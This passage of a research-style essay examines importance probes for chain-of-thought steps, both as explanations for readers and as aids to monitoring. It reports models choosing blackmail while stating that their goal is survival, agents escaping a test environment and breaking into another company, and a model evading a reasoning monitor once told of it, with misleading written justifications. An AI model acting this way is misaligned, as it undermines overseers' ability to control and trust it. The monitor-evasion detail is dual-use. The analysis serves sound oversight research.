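If the importance shift made no difference, the second explanation would become more likely, but only once the researcher had ruled out a failed intervention. The later layers might restore the signal, or the model might use a part of it that a linear shift doesn't change. Training a new probe on the shifted activations would help detect both problems. The second problem should be fairly small, because adding an intermediate layer to Nikankin and colleagues' linear probe raised its accuracy by only a few points.

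## Explaining a chain of thought with importance scores

Suppose someone asks why the model answered 25 weeks in the bicycle problem. A good explanation would be that it added the gifts to get 100 dollars, subtracted that from the price to get 400, and divided the result by 16 dollars a week. This explanation includes which steps mattered, what each one contributed, and which later steps depended on it. An importance probe identifies only which steps mattered. It might score the sum at 0.8 and the subtraction at 0.9, but we couldn't tell from these scores that the subtraction used the sum.

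Readers can try to fill in the rest from the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) accepts that people can sometimes read a chain of thought as logical steps toward the answer, but argues that the text still isn't a faithful explanation of the computation. A reader's account could therefore be mathematically sound without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

### Whether readers can see the links

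In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier step a later one depends on, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 GSM8K problems. To find the dependencies, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest of the text up to a target sentence, and had the model write the target again. They counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence if another language model rated the similarity of the old and new versions at 2 or less out of 10. The reasoning model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't cause a difference.

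Each question showed a trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the one whose deletion changed the target. As a hint, they could see how the target would begin after that deletion. The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and answered the same 50 questions.

Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, and neither a technical education nor more time on a question made a significant difference. Participants were only slightly more accurate when they agreed. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

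However, the test measures something narrower than whether people understand the reasoning. In one question, the model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" People most often chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price, but the correct answer was "Okay, let's see." at the start of the trace. Without that opening, the model would have gone straight to its conclusion, but a reader looking for reasons would be unlikely to pick it.

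The effect of such a sentence may also be very small. If the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.51 and "Therefore" 0.49, almost any edit could make "Therefore" the more likely of the two. Levy and colleagues would then record a dependency even though the probabilities had barely changed.

Redundancy can cause the opposite error. If a sentence restates a price from the question, deleting it will often change nothing, because the price is still in the question. Participants who choose that sentence for its relevant information will then be wrong. This may be why they scored 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's traces, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's. The test also excludes the sentence just before the target, because the model would write it again. In an easy calculation, that sentence often contains the number the target needs.

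The study is therefore good evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a single sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how a calculation fits together. Its 29% is a baseline for importance scores to improve on. Probe scores might not help much, because each step has a single score, regardless of which later step the question is about.

### The core subsequence as an explanation

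Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the core subsequence, the set of steps left after their removal search, may be more informative to monitor and study than the full trace. They don't explicitly propose showing it to readers, but it is an obvious candidate for a summary. Its main advantage is that it is short. On HARP, their averages imply a core of roughly 12 to 15 steps for all five models, although the average full trace ranged from 96 to 191 steps. For OLMo-3, the core was about 13 steps out of 191. Unlike a summary written by a language model, a core also has a tested link to the answer, since the model can usually still answer correctly from the core alone.

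But the steps the search selects can be hard for people to follow. In the bicycle example, the core contained only the sum and the subtraction, because the search excluded the division as a shortcut. A reader would see that Chandler still needs 400 dollars, then an answer of 25 weeks, and would have to work out where the 25 came from. Core steps from real traces can also be unclear out of context, such as "So remainder 3." and "not perfect square." The attainability condition keeps the text probable for the model, but not necessarily clear to a person. An explanation for readers would probably have to restore at least some of the shortcuts.

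The core can also omit rejected alternatives and redundant checks. In one trace, GPT-OSS-20B has to find the smallest product of two numbers from the set −7, −5, −1, 1 and 3. It calculates the squares in case the same number can be used twice, and gets −21 either way. The model doesn't need the squares to answer, but without them a reader can't tell that it checked both interpretations. In another trace, OLMo-3 calculates a monthly fee of $7.42 and confirms that this gives the right bill for January. The check gives the reader a reason to trust the answer, even if the model could have answered without it.

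Rejected alternatives would matter even more in explaining a wrong answer. The search looks for steps that lead to the correct answer, so it can't find a core for a wrong one. A researcher could search instead for steps that lead to the model's own answer. But if the model had considered the right method and rejected it, the new core might well omit that rejection, which would be central to explaining the mistake.

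The core also doesn't show what each step contributed. Nikankin and colleagues used their single-step interventions to try to sort steps by function. If a step mattered only for its exact wording, for example, paraphrasing it should have an unusually large effect. But the attempt was inconclusive because the interventions had highly correlated effects. When one strongly changed the activations of later steps, the others usually did too.

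A language model can still label steps from the text. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o do this, and also had it list the earlier sentences that each sentence used. Such labels describe what a step appears to do, which can differ from its effect. For example, the statements about survival made little difference to whether models chose blackmail.

### Links between steps

To show which later steps depended on an earlier one, researchers can measure the links directly. Nikankin and colleagues already compute one kind of link, gradient influence, during their search:

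I(sᵢ, sⱼ) = ‖∂(Σ Pₜ) / ∂Eᵢ‖

Here sᵢ is an earlier step and Eᵢ its input vectors. The sum adds the probabilities Pₜ of the tokens in a later step sⱼ, and the bars give the overall size of the gradient. A diagram of the strongest links would roughly show how the reasoning steps depend on each other. However, a gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a step, which can differ from the effect of removing the step.

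Bogdan and colleagues measure links by masking a sentence, so that later tokens can't attend to it, and also by resampling:

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ) − P(F appears | a different sentence)

F is a later sentence, which counts as appearing in a rollout if the rollout contains a close match. Suppose the sum of the gifts appears in 92% of rollouts after the plan to add them up, and in 52% after a different opening. The link from the plan to the sum is then 0.40. A negative link means the earlier sentence makes the later one less likely.

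One example of masking uses the trace about the hexadecimal number 66666, in which the model first proposes 20 bits and later gets 19. Masking revealed a strong link from sentence 12, where the model decides to check its first answer, to sentence 43, where it notices the conflict between the two answers. It also revealed strong links from sentence 43 to sentence 65, where the model returns to the conflict, and from sentence 12 to sentence 66, where it explains why 20 was wrong.

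This comes much closer to an explanation than a list of scores does, because it connects the early mistake to its correction. But it covers only one trace, and the researchers picked a few links from more than 2,000 possible pairs of sentences, which makes a coherent story easier to find. Masking and resampling also agreed only weakly across their 20 traces, so a different measure might have led to a different story.

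A probe score and masking could be combined as follows for the bicycle trace, again with invented results:

| Step | Probe score | Later steps most affected by masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan: add up the gifts | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2. Gifts = 100 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 3. Still needs 400 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 4. 400 ÷ 16 = 25 | unreliable, since training excludes shortcuts | 5, 6 |

The links show that the sum fed into the subtraction and the subtraction into the division. They also restore the plan to the explanation, despite its low score. Masking a step takes only one forward pass, so a researcher could measure every link in a 96-step trace without using a probe to choose the steps. The score would be more useful for deciding which links to show a reader.

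The links should also predict what happens when someone edits the trace. If step 4 depends on step 3, changing the 400 to 300 should usually change the division, unless the model corrects the error.

### Training a model to describe its own computations

A model's description of itself in ordinary language could in principle cover everything an explanation needs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on a target model, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict the results in words. The task most similar to predicting step importance used MMLU questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. The copy had to predict whether the hint would change the target's answer, and to what. In another task, it predicted how replacing some of the target's activations would affect the target's completion of a factual sentence.

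The table shows how often each model predicted the effect on Qwen3-8B exactly:

| Model making the prediction | Effect of a hint | Effect of replaced activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model's privileged access to its own internals helps it explain itself better than another model can. Yet probes predict a model's removal labels about as well from another model's activations as from its own. These findings seem to conflict, but they concern different tasks. Whether a hint changes Qwen's answer depends on how sure Qwen was without it, while most models probably need the same calculations to solve a mathematics problem.

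The advantage may also come partly from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. In a third task, the models described which inputs activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions, and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

All three tasks used short inputs or single features, so they don't show that a model could describe how it used the steps of a long trace. Extending the method to long traces would require training examples from experiments on those steps. Deleting one step rarely changes the answer, so a model trained on single deletions could do well by always predicting no change. Examples based on sets of steps, or on links between steps, would avoid this problem.

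A model's self-description would also reproduce any errors in the experimental results used to train the model, and fluent wording could make those errors harder to notice. Even for hints, about one in six of the trained model's predictions was at least partly wrong. Li and colleagues warn that such descriptions could make users overestimate how trustworthy a model is. They say people must always check the descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

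### Tests with readers

The evidence for explaining a trace with core subsequences, links or self-descriptions comes from experiments with models, not with readers. Bogdan and colleagues released an interface that draws important sentences as larger nodes and connects sentences that affect each other. They suggest that it may help people interpret and debug reasoning models, but this has not been shown.

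*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a user study, compared several other ways of presenting reasoning on the same problems. Participants' preferences did not match their performance, and simpler chains of thought helped them more with finding errors. It therefore wouldn't be enough to ask readers whether highlighted steps or a diagram made the reasoning seem clearer.

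*ReTrace* (2025), a study of interactive visualisations, asked participants more specific questions. They had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident in its answer, and name any steps that seemed unnecessary. Researchers would need to intervene on the steps to score the last question objectively, because a step can look redundant to a reader even though the model's answer depends on it.

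Researchers could test importance scores directly by giving one group of readers the plain trace, another the trace with scores, and a third the trace with scores and links. Each group would then predict the result of a new edit, such as what the model will answer if the gifts come to 180 dollars instead of 100. The links would have to come from a different kind of experiment, since otherwise participants could read the answer off the diagram. The researchers should also record participants' confidence, because scores that raised confidence without improving accuracy would do harm.

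## Monitoring a model with importance scores

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the response, have the model try again or send the reasoning to a person. Importance scores might improve monitoring by showing which parts of the reasoning affected what the model did. This benefit depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters, which has become less certain during 2026.

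### The state of chain-of-thought monitoring

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring can work. First, models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through the layers and can return to the lower ones only through a token that the model writes. A long enough series of dependent calculations must therefore pass through the text. Second, models often write out thoughts they could have kept in their activations, including remarks such as "Let's hack".

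They also warned that both could change. Training that rewards only the final answer might make the text less readable, and training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning might teach it to leave things out. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' lack of control as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one example, Astra filled its chain with a description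 of a sunlit desk, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated question correctly.

Most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. When the two models' chains were equally long, the gap between them largely closed, though it remained in a few tests. Astra can also do more without a chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that without one, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

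OpenAI also instructed Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor given only the chain of thought caught every successful attack at first, but substantially fewer after the researchers told Astra that such a monitor was present. Some of these later attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that was also given Astra's actions caught them all. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text.

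In the more recent *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and other OpenAI researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique so far that nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

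Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe extra training that rewards a model for writing chains that are informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose chains had deliberately been made less monitorable.

An importance probe scores written reasoning steps, so it has nothing to score when the model writes no chain of thought. It can help only with misbehaviour that leaves some trace in the text.

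### Pointing a reviewer to the important steps

The simplest proposal is to have a human or automated reviewer concentrate on the steps with high scores. Nikankin and colleagues suggest monitoring the core subsequence but do not test this. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes real-time monitoring, but its abstract reports no test of it.

The proposal assumes that a reviewer only needs to see the steps that affected the outcome, but the blackmail traces are a counterexample. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had little measured effect on whether the model chose blackmail, so a perfect importance probe would give them low scores. A reviewer would still want to read them, because a sentence can reveal something about a model without having caused its decision. Using the scores to decide what to read first would therefore be safer than using them to hide low-scoring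 steps.

The existing labels also don't fit this use well. Removal labels depend on whether the model still reaches the correct answer, but there is no correct answer when an agent (a model that acts through tools) deletes a file it should have left alone. Researchers would instead have to measure whether the agent still deletes the file when they remove a step. Removing a step is harder here than in a mathematics solution, because the step may have led the agent to run a command whose output would remain in the trace.

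Nikankin and colleagues tested their probes only on mathematics, and Jia and Mu used arithmetic and general questions. The abstract of *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* includes no results on deception, agent tasks or reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. It is therefore still unknown how accurate importance probes are on the behaviour that monitors are meant to catch.

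### Flagging reasons that score low

A monitor could also compare a trace's stated reasons with their importance scores. If a prominent justification for an action gets a low score from the probe, the model may have acted for a different reason. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking the monitor itself by testing whether the tokens it treats as important are also important according to methods that examine the model's internals.

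A recent result shows why monitoring with importance scores might be useful. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules of a simulated security task. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records. GPT-6 Astra's written reasons may have made the violations seem legitimate. If so, a warning that those reasons had little effect on its actions might have helped the reviewer discount them.

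This use assumes that a low score means the model didn't rely on the reason, but a low score is only weak evidence of that. Honest traces also contain plenty of reasoning that makes no difference, particularly on easy questions, so the monitor would flag many honest traces.

The monitor could also miss a misleading reason that does affect the answer. In one of the health tests in the system card, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in the chain of thought seemed independent of the change. Suppose a patient's stated opinion leads a model to look for arguments that support it, and the model then bases its answer on those arguments. The arguments are important to the answer, so even a perfect probe would give them high scores. The monitor would detect a reason that the model added after deciding, but not one that the patient's opinion had led it to adopt.

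### Shortening traces and assigning compute

A system could also use importance scores to shorten a long trace, deleting low-scoring steps to free space in the model's context, the text it can use at one time. Nikankin and colleagues did not use their probe this way, but they note that other researchers have shortened traces using perplexity, token attribution and separate verifier models. The savings from ending traces early came from probes that detect when the model has settled on an answer, not from importance probes.

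Deleting a step that the model doesn't need now is safe only if the model won't need it later. Removal labels can't establish this, because they record only whether the model can answer immediately without the step. Suppose an agent notes early on that one folder contains the only backup of a database. The note is irrelevant to its current task, fixing a web page, so it scores low and the system deletes it. An hour later the agent has to free disk space and, without the note, may delete the backup.

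*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* also proposes using the scores to allocate computation, but its abstract doesn't report a test of this. For instance, an investigator could reserve experiments that need more computation for the steps that the probe flags. With a probe that was right 80% of the time, this would reduce the computation for an average HARP trace from GPT-OSS-20B by about 70% and miss about three of the 14 core steps. This is probably the safest use of the scores, because the experiments would reveal the false alarms. It still depends on the probe being as accurate on whole traces as on the steps in its test set.

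### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on important steps and 80% of the time on unimportant ones. If π is the share of steps that are important, the share of flags that are right is

precision = 0.8π / [0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)]

The table applies this to 1,000 steps:

| Important steps | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
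| 22% | 176 | 156 | 53% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

The first row is a balanced test set, like the one Nikankin and colleagues used. In the second, the share of important steps is within the range they found for the core as a share of the sufficient prefix. In the third, it is close to the share of steps that Du and colleagues found consequential with thinking mode off. The probe is equally accurate in all three rows. Each flag multiplies the odds that a step is important by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so odds of 1 to 49 rise only to 4 to 49.

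Accuracy on a balanced test set hides this problem. If 2% of steps are important and the probe catches 80% of them, at least half its flags will be right only if it flags no more than about 1.6% of the unimportant steps. An accuracy of 80% alone does not show whether the probe could achieve this at any threshold.

The problem is worse when the monitor looks for rare misbehaviour. Suppose one trace in 1,000 hides the model's real reason for an action. If a monitor flags 80% of these traces and 20% of honest ones, only about one flag in 250 will be correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the response takes little effort, such as having the model generate another action. It would be much less useful if a person had to review every flag.

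### Activation probes already in use

Developers have already deployed activation probes as monitors, although for a different purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that screen users' prompts for attempted cyberattacks. Running a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt.

The probes' main weakness was long prompts. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts, then hid attacks in prompts that were mostly computer code and could be around a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes only one part in 9,000 to a plain average. The probe they selected missed 3%. It uses learned weights to average over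 windows of ten tokens, then takes the highest result. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The selected probe handled other changes in the data less well. It missed 9% of short, direct attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks.

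The researchers combined these results into one error rate that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe's error was 2.64%, slightly worse than Flash's 2.04%. When the probe classified the clear cases and Flash classified the uncertain 8%, the error was lower than with either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped.

An importance probe could also be less accurate on unfamiliar data. Researchers have trained these probes on mathematics traces of at most a few hundred sentences, while an agent may work for hours and fill its context with code, web pages and error messages. Taking the highest-scoring window would not solve this, because the probe already scores one step at a time and each step's activations still reflect everything before it.

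Probes are also the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the full record. OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging for layered monitoring, but it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

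Probing a model requires access to its activations, which usually only the developer has. An outside auditor could instead run the full chain of thought through an open model and probe that model's activations, but would need permission to do so. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which would have ruled out that approach.

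Training a model against a probe may also make the probe unreliable, because the model could learn to change the activations the probe reads without changing its own behaviour.

### A test that would justify deployment

A useful test would measure whether importance scores help a monitor catch more misbehaviour, since a probe can predict its labels well without helping the monitor. The test could use a setting like OpenAI's sabotage evaluations. In these, an agent receives an ordinary coding task and a hidden instruction to do something forbidden, such as disabling a monitor, and an automatic check determines whether it succeeded. The researchers know which traces contain a violation, but the monitor never sees the instruction.

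The researchers would first train the importance probe on separate tasks, with labels based on whether removing or resampling steps changes what the agent does. They would fix the probe's threshold before the test. The test itself would compare five versions of the monitor, with the same computing budget for each:

1. The monitor sees the full trace and the agent's actions.
2. It also sees the importance scores.
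3. It sees the same scores shuffled among the steps, which shows whether any highlighting helps.
4. It sees scores from a classifier trained on the text alone.
5. It sees the output of an activation probe trained directly to detect violations.

The traces should include long ones and kinds of task that are new to the probe. In some traces, the agent should know about the monitor or be told to evade it, because Astra's behaviour changed under those conditions. Some violations should come from agents that were not told to misbehave, even if collecting them takes much longer, because an agent following a hidden instruction may reason differently from one that chooses to break a rule.

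The main result would be the share of violations caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. If the scores raised that share from 70% to 80%, the researchers would need about 290 violations for each version of the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or probably fewer if they tested every version on the same traces. They would also need many ordinary traces, sampled at their natural frequency. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in 3,000 of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms in a million tasks.

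They should also count the violations that were visible only in low-scoring steps. If the monitor missed more of these with the scores than without them, the highlighting would have led it to overlook useful evidence.

Deployment would be justified if the real scores helped more than the shuffled and text-based ones, and if the improvement held in long traces and when the agent tried to evade detection. The scores would also have to catch violations that the direct probe missed. Otherwise the developer could use the direct probe, which would not require expensive experiments to label each step's importance.
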